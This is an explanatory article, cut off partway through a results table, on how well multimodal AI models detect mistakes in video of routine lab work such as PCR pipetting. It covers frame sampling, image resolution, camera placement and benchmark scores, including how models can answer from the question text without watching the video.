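# How well multimodal models perceive laboratory technique from video

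## What models are asked to see at the laboratory bench

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Research groups now test whether these models can identify mistakes in video of people doing experiments by hand. The experiments are mostly routine molecular biology and cell culture, with tasks such as moving small volumes of liquid between tubes, feeding cells in dishes, and following a protocol (the written list of steps, materials and amounts for an experiment).

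Suppose a worker is setting up a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The worker puts half a microlitre of sample DNA, a droplet about a millimetre across, into the first tube. To start the second tube, the worker dips the same plastic tip into the shared stock of primers, the short DNA strands that mark where copying begins. A trace of the sample is now in the primers and will go into every reaction that uses them. Nothing looks wrong, because the liquids are clear and the volumes are right.

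PCR makes large quantities of DNA from traces, so contamination can produce false-positive results, according to WHO's *Dos and Don’ts for molecular testing*. *Inexpensive Multiplexed Library Preparation for Megabase-Sized Genomes*, a protocol for preparing DNA for sequencing, advises using only fresh pipette tips to draw up samples and primers. A worker who reuses a tip may learn of the mistake hours later, if the negative control (a tube with everything in it except sample DNA) contains a PCR product.

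To catch tip reuse as it happens, a model has to detect that the tip was in the DNA, follow the hand for the next few seconds, and establish that it never went to the waste container or the box of fresh tips. It also has to recognise that the next tube holds a different liquid, and it needs the rule, because one tip can properly dispense the same mixture into a row of clean, empty tubes. The movement is the same in both cases, so no single image shows whether it is good practice or tip reuse.

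### The tools, the rules and the model

A micropipette is a hand-held device that measures very small volumes of liquid. The user turns a dial to set the volume, pushes the shaft into a disposable plastic tip, and works a plunger with the thumb. *Revisiting the Micropipetting Techniques in Biomedical Sciences* (Pushparaj, 2020) describes the standard sequence. The user presses the plunger to a first stop while the tip is still in the air, dips the tip just below the surface, lets the plunger rise slowly, then presses it through to a second stop over the destination tube to expel all the liquid. Only the tip should touch the liquid, so changing the tip keeps one liquid from contaminating the next.

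Aseptic technique keeps unwanted microbes and foreign material out of a sample. For cell culture, it usually involves a biosafety cabinet, a partly enclosed workbench with a controlled flow of filtered air. *Best Practices of Blood Cultures in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* explains that a class II cabinet protects both the worker and the sample. The airflow keeps the space clean but doesn't sterilise it, so workers need other precautions. *Cell-based fish production case study for developing a food safety plan* describes two habits, and a camera can record lapses in either. Workers use alcohol to disinfect everything that enters the cabinet, and they put it all in beforehand so that their arms move in and out as little as possible.

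Some rules of aseptic technique have less evidence behind them than others. Several manuals tell microbiologists to work close to a lit Bunsen burner, on the theory that rising air carries microbes away. DeVincent, Carretta and colleagues (2026), in *As a component of aseptic technique, Bunsen burners do not universally decrease*, set open plates 10 cm from lit and unlit burners and found no average difference in the number of bacteria that settled on them. In video tests, an expert who labels a clip "error" is recording a broken rule, which does not always mean that the sample was spoiled.

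*LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how multimodal models are usually built. A vision encoder processes the images or frames, a language model interprets them and writes text, and training aligns the two in a shared representation so that the model can connect a picture of a pipette with the word. The model typically receives video as a selection of still frames, so anything that happens between two frames is missing from its input. LabOS is a Stanford and Princeton system that pairs such a model with smart glasses. The same group assembled LabSuperVision (LSV), a collection of laboratory videos with protocols and labelled errors.

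### Sorting errors by what it takes to see them

Cong and colleagues labelled the errors in LSV by what went wrong, with types such as sterile breach, step mismatch and timing deviation. These labels make sense for a laboratory manager but are awkward for testing perception, because "sterile breach" covers both brushing a tip against the bench for half a second and failing to change a tip. The table instead sorts errors by the evidence a viewer needs to spot them.

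| Kind of error | Example | What a viewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brief event | The tip touches the bench on its way to the tube | Movement: frames from the moment of contact |
| Missing event | No tip change between DNA and primers; no wash between two reagents | Memory of the whole interval, and the protocol or rule that made the event necessary |
| Wrong quantity | 10 µl where the protocol has 1 µl | Often one sharp frame of the dial or the liquid level, and the protocol |
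| Bad state | Culture medium has turned cloudy | One frame, better with an earlier one for comparison |
| Wrong order or duration | A step skipped, or mixing cut short | Memory, a clock or a count, and the protocol |

A brief contact between a tip and the bench is easy to miss because the frames before and after it show a tip that looks clean. Even a still of the contact may not be enough to identify it. A camera flattens depth, so a tip resting on the bench can look the same as one hovering just above it, and a viewer can tell them apart only from the movement before and after.

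Detecting a missing event is a logical problem as much as a visual one. One clear frame of a tip going into the waste proves that the worker removed it, but proving that the worker didn't change tips requires footage of the entire interval between two draws. If the worker is wearing the camera and looks away during that interval, the video may not show whether the tip was changed. Omissions like this are common in the test material. *LSV*, YinkaiW's description of the dataset on Hugging Face, gives five examples of the deliberate errors in the videos. Four are omissions: a skipped pipetting step, unchanged tips, a missed incubation or mixing step, and a forgotten reagent. The fifth is adding reagents in the wrong order.

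A model that correctly reads the dial on a pipette has identified the volume the worker intended to dispense, but the volume that reaches the tube may differ. The recipe for a 50 µl reaction in *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a teaching guide, has eight additions: 33 µl of water and seven others ranging from 8 µl down to 0.5 µl. *Design and Validation of a Pressure-Driven Liquid Metering System* reports that many pipetting measurements by a group of ten novices fell outside tolerance, most often with water at 20 µl or less, a range that includes all seven smaller additions. Pushparaj notes that dipping the tip too deep can draw up extra liquid, that dipping it too shallow lets in air, and that the warmth of a hand during a long session can expand the air inside the pipette. Pushparaj also advises against setting a pipette below a tenth of its maximum. The smallest pipette in the PCR guide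 covers 1 to 10 µl, so the recipe's two 0.5 µl additions fall below that limit even if the worker makes no mistake.

A single frame is best at showing states. For example, bacteria growing in a culture without antibiotics make the medium cloudy or change its colour, and a photograph can show that. *LabProc and Tacit*, a benchmark paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents six tasks that range from recognising a state in a single frame to matching clips that all share the same nominal physical state, so that naming the state no longer helps.

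A model has to keep track of the most information when it checks the order and duration of steps. DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA in PCR, comes in thick glycerol, so the PCR guide calls for pipetting the mixture up and down at least 20 times to disperse it. A single frame doesn't show whether the worker has done this eight times or 20. A recording can also be too short to include a long wait. The example protocol in *Supplementary Methods and Notes*, the supplement to LabOS, includes a 20-minute incubation, but Cong and colleagues give 2 to 10 minutes as the typical length of an LSV session (a recording of a whole procedure). A model would have to infer the wait from a visible timer or timestamps, or assume it happened.

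Some causes of failure can't be seen. *Prevention and Detection of Mycoplasma Contamination in Cell Culture* (Nikfarjam and Farzaneh, 2011) reports that mycoplasmas, tiny bacteria without cell walls, can reach ten million per millilitre while the culture looks and behaves normally, even under a light microscope. *Best practices for generating and analyzing 16S rRNA amplicon data* adds aerosols from hasty pipetting, as well as PCR reagents contaminated through poor handling or storage. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* mentions a reagent added at the wrong temperature. When a PCR fails for a hidden reason like these, the guide recommends making fresh reagents and swapping them in one at a time until the faulty one is found, a test that video cannot replace.

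The labels in a video test cover only part of what makes an experiment succeed. *FineBio* (2024), a dataset of filmed mock experiments, reports checking whether people carried out the steps correctly, but not whether the amounts were right or the reaction worked. A "correct" label in such a dataset means that the steps followed the protocol.

### What the scores mean

In a perception test, a model judges footage with known labels, and nobody acts on its answer. Experts normally set the labels, which are the ground truth. Suppose a test has 200 clips, each a short video of one action. The worker performs the action correctly in 170 clips (85%) and makes an error in the other 30.

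Accuracy is the share of all clips that the model judges rightly. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it reports, and specificity is the share of correct clips that it passes as correct. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real; a reported error where none occurred is a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here is how two imaginary models would do, one that answers "correct" every time and one that makes a real but flawed attempt:

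| | Always "correct" | Flawed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Correct clips passed, of 170 | 170 | 136 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 78.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 70% |
| Specificity | 100% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Precision | undefined | 38% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless model higher, but balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not. If a model ignores the video and answers "error" at random with probability p, its expected sensitivity is p and its expected specificity is 1 − p, so its expected balanced accuracy is one half for any p. This is the chance level, the expected score of a model that guesses without using the video. For accuracy on a question with six equally likely options, the chance level is one in six, about 17%.

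Precision has its own weakness because it depends on how common errors are. If the flawed detector is given 1,000 clips with only 20 errors, it catches 14 and raises 196 false alarms. About one alarm in fifteen is then correct, although the detector's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Datasets with staged errors may well contain far more mistakes than a normal day at the bench. If so, precision measured on them will be higher than the model would achieve in ordinary lab work.

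The 85% in the example is close to a real case. The LabOS supplement describes LSV as having equal proportions of videos with and without errors, but its statistics table lists 36 issues across 242 videos. If those are individual errors, at least 85% of the videos are error-free. The mix matters because the supplement's "error detection accuracy" is plain accuracy, the proportion of video segments that a model correctly classifies as compliant or violating.

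The share of error-free videos matters for graded scores too. In the LSV benchmark, graders rate a model's list of errors from 0 to 5. For an error-free video, answering "no errors" earns 5 and inventing errors earns 0 to 2. For a video with errors, finding none of them earns 0. A model that always answered "no errors" would therefore average 2.5 if half the videos were error-free, and about 4.25 if 85% were. The highest average that human graders gave for error detection in 2025 was 2.03, for GPT-4o. Always answering "no errors" would have scored higher if at least half of the test videos were error-free and the graders followed the rubric. A low average may therefore reflect false alarms as much as missed errors, and readers cannot distinguish the two from the average alone.

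### Who wants the answer

Makers of bench assistants want models that can detect departures from a protocol. LabOS compares what a scientist's glasses record with the protocol and warns the wearer when the two differ. Stanford's licensing office lists the platform as a laboratory prototype, with training and skill transfer among its applications. False alarms are a serious problem for such a product, because a scientist who finds that fourteen of every fifteen warnings are wrong will switch them off and miss the real error. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto researcher outside the project, told Scientific American that shared standards and validation will be critical as such systems move into experiments.

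Assessors of AI capabilities, by contrast, want to know whether a model could coach a novice through work that normally requires an experienced colleague standing alongside. They can tolerate more false alarms than a manufacturer can, because a patient novice may still benefit from a coach that is often wrong. They need to know which errors the model catches, and whether it caught them by watching the hands or by guessing from the protocol and the objects on the bench. Only a trial with people can measure whether a novice then does better work.

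## How bench video is reduced to model input

One 90-second LSV recording shows a worker setting up a PCR and failing to change tips. The camera recorded about 30 frames a second, each 3,840 by 2,880 pixels, for a total of roughly 2,700 frames. LSV also supplies a copy of each video that is 640 pixels wide. A model given one frame a second from the smaller copy receives 90 frames, which together contain less than a thousandth of the pixels the camera recorded.

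### From the camera to visual tokens

Video first loses detail in the camera. The camera collects light for a fraction of a second for each frame, so fast movement blurs. If a pipette tip moves at 30 cm a second and the exposure lasts a sixtieth of a second, the tip travels 5 mm during the exposure and appears smeared over that distance. The camera then compresses the recording by storing a complete frame only occasionally and, in between, mostly the changes from one frame to the next. Heavy compression removes small, faint detail, such as the edge of a clear droplet on a white bench.

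Next, in a step called frame sampling, software or a developer chooses which still images from the video go to the model, usually at even intervals. The software may shrink these frames. The vision encoder then divides each frame into small squares, called patches, and converts them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model processes in one sequence with the words of the prompt. The number of tokens a model can handle at once is its context window. Using more frames, or more detail in each frame, fills more of that window.

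According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and counts 1.2 tokens per patch. A full-size frame from the PCR recording needs 120 × 90 = 10,800 patches, or 12,960 tokens, so 90 frames need almost 1.2 million tokens. A 640 by 480 copy needs 300 patches, or 360 tokens, so 90 copies need 32,400. LSV provides the small copies for faster testing, but they may omit fine detail.

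### How much video current models accept

Gemini models take a video file directly. By default, according to Google's developer guide of September 2026, the system extracts one frame a second and uses 66 tokens for each at low resolution or 258 at high resolution. A context window of a million tokens can therefore hold about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives tighter limits for several models on its own platform, about 45 minutes with sound or an hour without. It also lists models with smaller context windows, which accept roughly 12 or 25 minutes at most. The limits may differ for Gemini 4 Argon, a later model whose entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* was updated in October 2026.

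OpenAI's image guide, as of October 2026, lists only still-image formats as accepted input, so a developer who wants GPT-6 Astra to judge a video has to extract the frames first. One request can hold up to 1,500 images, enough to cover 25 minutes of video at one frame per second. The request must also stay under 512 MB, or about 340 kB per image at that maximum, so the frames may need further compression. Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights, also processes video as a sequence of frames. NVIDIA lists the model's context window as 256,000 tokens.

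Even a ten-minute LSV session fits easily into Gemini at the default settings, but it may not fit at settings that capture more detail. Google lets developers raise the frame rate, and at ten frames a second the session has 6,000 frames. At 66 tokens per frame, the session takes up 396,000 tokens and fits in a million-token window, but at 258 tokens per frame it takes up about 1.5 million and is too long. The developer then has to use fewer frames, accept less detail in each frame, or split the session into pieces. If the session is split and a tip touches DNA in one piece and primers in the next, neither piece shows both contacts. Assistants that process live video in short windows face this problem constantly.

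Published tests have often given models much less footage than they could accept. *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from laboratory videos in JoVE, a journal that publishes filmed experimental methods. It gave each model 8 frames from clips averaging 8 seconds and 32 frames from segments averaging 48 seconds. For whole procedures, which average about 8 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4 got 96 frames, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 128, and MiMo-VL got 512. In its own tests at the time, reported in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, Google sampled one frame a second for most benchmarks and then thinned the result to at most 256 frames, so any video longer than about four minutes got less than one frame a second.

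### Events that fall between frames

Suppose an event lasts d seconds and the sampled frames are T seconds apart. If the event is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames, the chance that at least one frame captures it is min(1, d/T). The table gives this chance for a tip that touches the bench for 0.3 seconds and for a tip change that takes 2 seconds.

| Frames sampled | Seconds between frames | Chance of catching a 0.3-second touch | Chance of catching a 2-second tip change |
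|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 a second | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 256 over 10 minutes | 2.3 | 13% | 85% |
| 128 over 8 minutes 9 seconds | 3.8 | 8% | 52% |
| 10 over 5 minutes | 30 | 1% | 7% |

The fourth row shows what GPT-5 received for an ExpVid video of average length. Even at one frame a second, 70% of the touches do not appear in any frame. Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

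Sparse frames also cause false alarms. When frames are 3.8 seconds apart, nearly half of proper tip changes happen entirely between two frames. Unless the frames contain another clue, such as a new gap in the tip box, they look the same as if the worker had reused the tip. A model that reports reuse whenever it detects no change will wrongly flag about half of proper tip changes, while one that assumes the tip was changed will miss real reuse.

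One frame is often too few to confirm a contact. To guarantee k frames of an event that lasts d seconds, the sampling rate must be at least k/d frames a second. A 0.3-second touch therefore requires about 3.3 frames a second to guarantee one frame and 10 to guarantee three.

The same arithmetic limits test scores. If every error in a test is a 0.3-second touch and the model gets one frame a second, a model that recognises every touch it is shown and passes everything else as correct has 30% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. Guessing lowers this score, because raising an alarm at random on a share p of the remaining clips increases sensitivity by 0.7p but reduces specificity by p. A score well above 65% would mean the model was using something other than the contact, perhaps the worker's reaction or a difference in how the error clips were staged.

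More frames do not help every model. Xu and colleagues tested three open-weight models on ExpVid's whole-procedure questions with varying numbers of frames. Accuracy was near zero with no frames and rose as they added some. InternVL3.5 peaked at around 128 frames and then got worse, while MiMo-VL and Kimi-VL kept improving up to 256, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their training on long videos. The questions were fill-in-the-blank and covered an experiment's findings, so answering them depends much less on split-second events than detecting errors does. Even 256 frames from a video of average length have only a 16% chance of capturing a 0.3-second touch, so the results don't establish what frame rate a bench supervisor needs.

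### Detail that is too small for the frame

If a camera's view is 600 mm wide, a 640-pixel-wide image has about 1.1 pixels per millimetre of bench, and a 3,840-pixel-wide image has 6.4. A perfectly spherical one-microlitre droplet would be 1.24 mm across. The table shows how much of the picture the droplet occupies at several frame sizes, assuming that the original frame is 3,840 by 2,880 pixels, as in LSV.

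| Frame width | Where it applies | Pixels per millimetre | Width of the droplet in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | Every model tested by Xu and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 512 | GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 640 | LSV's small copies | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| About 1,830 | GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| About 2,200 | Claude's high-resolution models | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 3,840 | Original frame; GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 6.4 | 7.9 |

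The Claude figure follows from Anthropic's published resizing rules. Claude's high-resolution models allow 2,576 pixels on the longest side and 4,784 tokens per image, with one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. A frame of this shape reaches the token limit first.

The digits on a pipette's volume display are also too small to read in the 640-pixel copy, where digits 3 mm tall are about 3 pixels high, compared with 19 pixels in the original. The level of liquid in a tip is lost too. ExpVid's 224-pixel frames come out worst in the table, but the 60 cm field may understate their detail, because a film crew can move in close. Xu and colleagues used the same frame size for every model to make the comparison fair, so their scores can't show how much the models would have gained from sharper pictures.

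The number of tokens matters as well as the number of pixels. If Gemini's 66 low-resolution tokens divide a 60 by 45 cm view equally, each covers a square more than 6 cm across, enough to hold several PCR tubes. With 258 tokens, the square is about 3 cm across. GPT-6 Astra's patches at original detail are 5 mm across. A token can represent more than one fact about its square, so a droplet isn't necessarily lost, but the same token also has to represent everything around the droplet.

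Cropping reduces the number of tokens without losing resolution. A 15 cm window around the hands, cut from the original frame, is 960 pixels wide and keeps the original 6.4 pixels per millimetre. GPT-6 Astra would need 828 tokens for it, compared with 12,960 for the full frame. But a person or another program has to find the hands first, and the crop may leave out the tip box or waste container that would show whether the worker changed tips.

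Google now lets the model do some of this choosing. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model searches a video in several passes, loads sound, a transcript or frames as needed, and resamples interesting stretches at a higher frame rate. Its intended uses include counting repeated movements and finding split-second changes that one frame a second would miss. PPC Land (2026) reports that on one long-video benchmark, the mode cut the average query from 397,600 tokens to 47,700 while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. Doshi and Lučić put the largest accuracy gain at 7%.

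Those gains come from standard video benchmarks, and bench work may be harder. A lecture's transcript can help the model find the right minute, but people mostly pipette in silence. The model also needs a cue to examine a particular second closely, and it gets none if a tip brushes the bench between two frames of the first pass. The mode seems better suited to questions like "did the worker change tips between the DNA and the primers?", where the protocol indicates which part of the video to search. Google still recommends the ordinary fixed-rate mode for short clips and when every frame matters.

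### Worn and fixed cameras

No frame rate can recover what is hidden from the camera. If a hand hides half of all contacts between tip and bench, the chance of catching a 0.3-second touch at one frame per second falls from 30% to 15%.

Egocentric video, filmed with a camera worn by the person doing the work, usually keeps the hands near the middle of the picture. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) reviews the problems with this kind of video. Turning the head causes large, unpredictable movement and blur. Hands and the objects they hold block the view of the action, and objects can leave the narrow frame and come back later. A worn camera looks down on the pipette, so the worker's fingers can easily hide the tip as it enters a tube. A fixed camera across the bench may have a clear view of the tip until the worker's arm or a rack gets in the way.

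Head movement measurably reduces models' accuracy on worn-camera video. Zamani and Ziaeetabar cite an experiment in which models had to name the step being performed in videos from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of skilled activities filmed from worn and fixed cameras at once. Stabilising the worn-camera footage around the hands improved top-1 accuracy, the share of first answers that were right, by 17%. The experiment tested recognition of whole steps, and most of the activities are nothing like pipetting, but the result suggests that some of the errors models make on egocentric video come from shaky footage rather than a lack of knowledge about the task.

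A wider lens shows more of the bench but in less detail. Half a metre from the bench, a lens with a 70-degree horizontal view covers a width of about 70 cm. A 100-degree lens covers about 119 cm, so the tip box is more likely to stay in view when the worker's head turns, but each millimetre gets 41% fewer pixels. Very wide lenses also bend the picture, and OpenAI warns that its models struggle with fisheye images.

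In cell culture, the worker's head stays outside the biosafety cabinet, so a worn camera films the hands through the cabinet's glass front window, as does a fixed camera in the room. Ceiling lights reflected in the glass can hide a tube. The reflection shifts when a worn camera moves with the head, so the next frame may be clear, but with a fixed camera it can cover the same spot for the whole session. Mounting the camera inside the cabinet avoids the glass but takes up working space, and the camera then needs disinfecting like everything else in there.

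Tips, tubes and most of the liquids are transparent. A camera picks them up mainly by their highlights and by how they distort the background, and both change with the angle. A dark, plain background helps, and so does a second camera. Two views from different directions can show whether there is a gap between tip and bench when either view alone is ambiguous. LSV includes some synchronised two-view recordings. Sending both views to a model doubles the number of tokens, so staying within a fixed token budget means halving either the frame rate or the detail.

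## Recognising tools, materials, quantities and actions

Before a model can judge whether a worker should have changed tips, it has to recognise the pipette, the tip box and the tubes, and work out what the hands are doing with them. Some actions are hard to tell apart even with a perfect view. A worker who moves clear liquid from one tube to another could be adding primers, enzyme or water, and the hand movements are the same for all three. To identify the liquid, a viewer has to know which tube it came from, or which step of the protocol comes next.

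ProBio (2023), a dataset of video from a molecular biology laboratory, includes a test of ambiguous actions like these and supplies protocol text to help resolve them. Researchers have since used its videos to test safety monitoring. FineBio, the dataset of mock experiments, has 14.5 hours of video of 32 people, filmed from several angles. Its labels divide protocols into steps and steps into small operations, and also mark where each object is and which one the hand is manipulating. In chemistry, *Activity recognition in scientific experimentation using multimodal visual encoding* (Gabrieli and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on its egocentric video performed best, ahead of general-purpose video models.

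A general-purpose model hasn't learned any laboratory's list of labels, so researchers usually test it by asking questions. ExpVid, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the largest such test described here, with 7,800 questions about 390 videos. Xu and colleagues built it because most multimodal models learn from general video and, in their view, lack the precision about materials, concentrations and tools that a laboratory assistant needs.

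### How Xu and colleagues made the questions

Xu and colleagues started with about 15,800 JoVE videos, each with a narration transcript and a peer-reviewed paper. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the transcripts on qualities such as clarity and continuity, and 5,879 videos passed. The team dropped unusually short or long videos and those that mostly showed a computer screen. Experts then picked 30 videos from each of 13 disciplines, most of them in biology, medicine and chemistry.

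The first of three levels of questions, fine-grained perception, has 4,035 questions about tools, materials, quantities and actions in short clips. To make them, the team cut each video into clips that matched single sentences of narration. DeepSeek-R1 picked out something the narrator had named, such as a tool, and a second model described the picture to check that the item was visible. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three wrong options that look similar to the right answer, serve a similar purpose or are often confused with it. About 50 annotators with training in the relevant fields reviewed the questions for all three levels and had to give a reason even when they approved one.

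One action question shows a person with a sieve and asks whether they are tapping it up and down to loosen material, sifting from side to side over a container (the correct answer), stirring what is inside, or holding it still while pouring. Another asks whether a person using a pipette at the wells of a cell plate is removing the medium, pouring in fresh medium, injecting a salt solution or mixing the contents. A still image of a pipette in a well fits at least three of these answers.

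The second level has 2,985 questions about segments that contain several steps. A model has to put the steps in order, list the steps shown, find a missing step, or predict the next one. The third level consists of the fill-in-the-blank questions about whole videos. These questions test scientific knowledge more than perception of technique. GPT-5 did best, filling in 56.4% of the blanks correctly, and the best open-weight model, Intern-S1, got 39.6%.

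### Scores on the fine-grained questions

Xu and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2025, and 15 undergraduates with no specialist background in biomedicine or related sciences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes the best closed model and the best open-weight model for each task. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

| | Tools | Materials | Quantities | Actions | Average |
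|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Undergraduates | 17.5 | 15.9 | 61.3 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 25.6 | 31.2 | 54.3 | 61.9 | 40.8 |
| Intern-S1 (July 2025), open weights | 38.9 | 35.2 | 58.9 | 73.8 | 49.9 |
| InternVL3-78B (April 2025), open weights | 35.1 | 34.3 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 51.6 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 71.9 | 53.3 |
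| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), no thinking | 53.1 | 45.9 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025), thinking | 52.7 | 50.7 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 60.2 |

The best models beat the students on every task, but the students are a poor baseline. They scored below chance on tools and materials, which is unlikely to be bad luck over so many questions. They may have left answers blank, or chosen wrong options that appealed to them because they didn't know the terms. Their reported average of 37.6% is also slightly high compared with the models' averages, because it is a plain mean of the four tasks, whereas the models' averages count every question equally. Calculated the models' way, the students' average is about 33%. A comparison with working laboratory scientists would be much more useful, but ExpVid doesn't have one.

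Some of the models' errors on tools are probably disagreements about names, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that models can't see the tools. One sample question lists "plastic bag" and "ziplock bag" as separate options, although a ziplock bag is a plastic bag. Another separates a Hamilton syringe from a gas-tight syringe, although Hamilton is a well-known maker of gas-tight syringes. Naming errors like these would matter little to someone who wants to know whether a tip touched the bench.

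The "quantities" category is also broader than its name suggests. Of the six worked examples that Xu and colleagues give, four are counts, such as the number of wells in a plate. The other two are the speed of a shaker, which appears on a display, and the capacity of a tube, which the annotator inferred from a "40" printed on its side. None concerns how much liquid went into a tube. A score of 73% on questions like these is evidence that a model can count and read markings, but not that it can check a volume.

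### What the video adds to the answer

Xu and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the fine-grained questions without any frames. The last column of this table shows the gain from the frames divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without them.

| | Text only | With frames | Gain in points | Share of text-only errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 21.4% | 52.7% | 31.3 | 40% |
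| Materials | 33.0% | 50.1% | 17.1 | 26% |
| Quantities | 52.4% | 65.2% | 12.8 | 27% |
| Actions | 63.4% | 72.6% | 9.2 | 25% |

Actions have the highest score, 72.6%, and the smallest gain from seeing the frames. A model can get most of that score by reading the question and picking the most sensible option. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.9% on actions with the frames, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Flash scored without them. An action score in the sixties is therefore weak evidence that a model perceived any action.

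The quantity questions have a similar weakness. In an illustration of the benchmark, one question is about the concentration of some ethanol, and the options are 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Ethanol and water are both clear, so the picture doesn't show the concentration unless a label is legible. But anyone who has worked in a laboratory would guess the correct answer, 70%, because it is the usual strength for disinfecting.

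Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling DeepSeek-R1 to write plausible wrong options and telling annotators to reject questions that gave away the answer. They read the gains from adding frames as proof that the benchmark depends on vision. That is fair for tools, where the text-only score was no better than chance, but for actions the frames removed only about a quarter of the text-only errors.

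### Why published demonstrations are an easy case

JoVE videos are made to teach a method, so their makers choose camera angles and lighting that show the important object clearly, and editors cut out the waiting and fumbling. Xu and colleagues then favoured the videos with the clearest and most continuous narration, and annotators kept only actions that they could verify by eye. ExpVid therefore does not test how models handle a head turning away or a hand that hides the tube for the whole clip.

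The narration makes the test easier even if the models never hear it, because it determines where each clip begins and ends. A clip that matches the sentence "add the primers" contains one complete action and little else. In an uncut session, a model would first have to find where the action starts.

Narration also limits what the questions can cover. The fine-grained questions start from something the narrator said, and narrators talk more about the experiment than about routine handling. A narrator will mention adding primers, but may well not mention throwing away the tip afterwards, putting a cap down or moving a hand over an open dish. Sound technique depends on these movements, and ExpVid probably has few questions about them.

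The people in the videos almost always do the work correctly, so a model that assumes they did will usually be right, and the score does not penalise the assumption. In footage with real mistakes, a model that made the same assumption would miss all of them.

### Scores from 2026

The newer *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audits 115 video benchmarks, looking for ways to answer their questions without properly watching the video. It sampled about 300 questions from each. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 both answered from the text alone, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the standard model for answering from frames. The table shows the results for ExpVid and for *SciVideoBench* (2025), which emphasises measurement, calculation and conceptual reasoning about filmed experiments.

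| | ExpVid | SciVideoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.3% | 10.0% |
| Question and options only | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| With one frame | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| With 32 frames | 64.5% | 65.0% |

On ExpVid, one frame from the middle of the video worked as well as 32. The margin of error with 300 questions is about 5 points, which could hide a small benefit from the extra frames but not a large benefit from seeing movement. A written summary of the video by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, worked nearly as well as the frames, at 62.7%. ExpVid's questions thus seem to require mostly object identities and the general scene from the video, which one picture or a paragraph can convey. LabProc's clip-matching task is designed to prevent models from relying on this information alone.

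SciVideoBench has the opposite pattern. One frame didn't help, while 32 frames added 11 points, so its questions seem to need information from several moments. But text alone was enough to score 54% on its ten-option questions. A model could score well through scientific knowledge and arithmetic while seeing rather little, so the benchmark's total score shouldn't count as a measure of perception.

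The 64.5% isn't directly comparable with the scores in the first table, because Song and colleagues appear to have mixed fine-grained questions with some from the second level. Their average chance level of 24.3% fits a sample of fine-grained, step-ordering and missing-step questions. Weighting Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2025 scores to match that sample gives about 42% without frames and 58% with them. On this rough comparison, the text-only score rose by about 10 points in a year and the score with video by about 7. In both years, adding frames removed about a quarter of the text-only errors, even though the 2026 test used larger frames and, for the short clips, more of them. Much of the apparent progress on ExpVid may therefore come from better guessing from the text.

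Models have still improved at perceiving video in general. Song and colleagues also assembled 840 of the hardest questions from 76 benchmarks, choosing ones that resisted their shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could extract frames and examine them with software tools, answered 79.3% correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 got 71.5% in the same set-up, and human volunteers got 55.0%. However, only one of the 840 questions came from ExpVid and none came from SciVideoBench. The newest models are clearly good at perceiving video in general, but it is an open question how much of that ability carries over to laboratory work.

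### From naming things to finding errors

Good recognition is enough to catch some errors. A model that reliably identifies tools can detect when a worker picks up the wrong pipette, and one that reads labels can detect the wrong bottle. If the model also names each action correctly, it can compare the sequence with the protocol and detect steps in the wrong order.

That comparison needs very high accuracy, though. The best action score in ExpVid is 80.8%. If a model named each of the eight additions in the PCR recipe with that accuracy, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right in only 18% of set-ups. It would misname about one and a half additions per set-up on average, and each of those could become a false alarm. ExpVid also gives models four options to choose from, which they wouldn't have in real lab work.

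A model could name every visible action accurately and still miss other errors, such as a worker not changing a pipette tip when they should have.

In one of ExpVid's second-level tasks, Xu and colleagues cut one step out of a segment, gave the model the full list of steps and asked which one was missing. This table compares the results with those for the other second-level tasks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the task of listing the steps shown, where the score is the number of steps in both the model's list and the true one, divided by the number in either.

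| | Random guessing | Undergraduates | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the steps in order | 25 | 69.8 | 86.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.1 (InternVL3-78B) |
| List the steps shown | – | 31.2 | 66.9 (GPT-5) | 45.5 (InternVL3-78B) |
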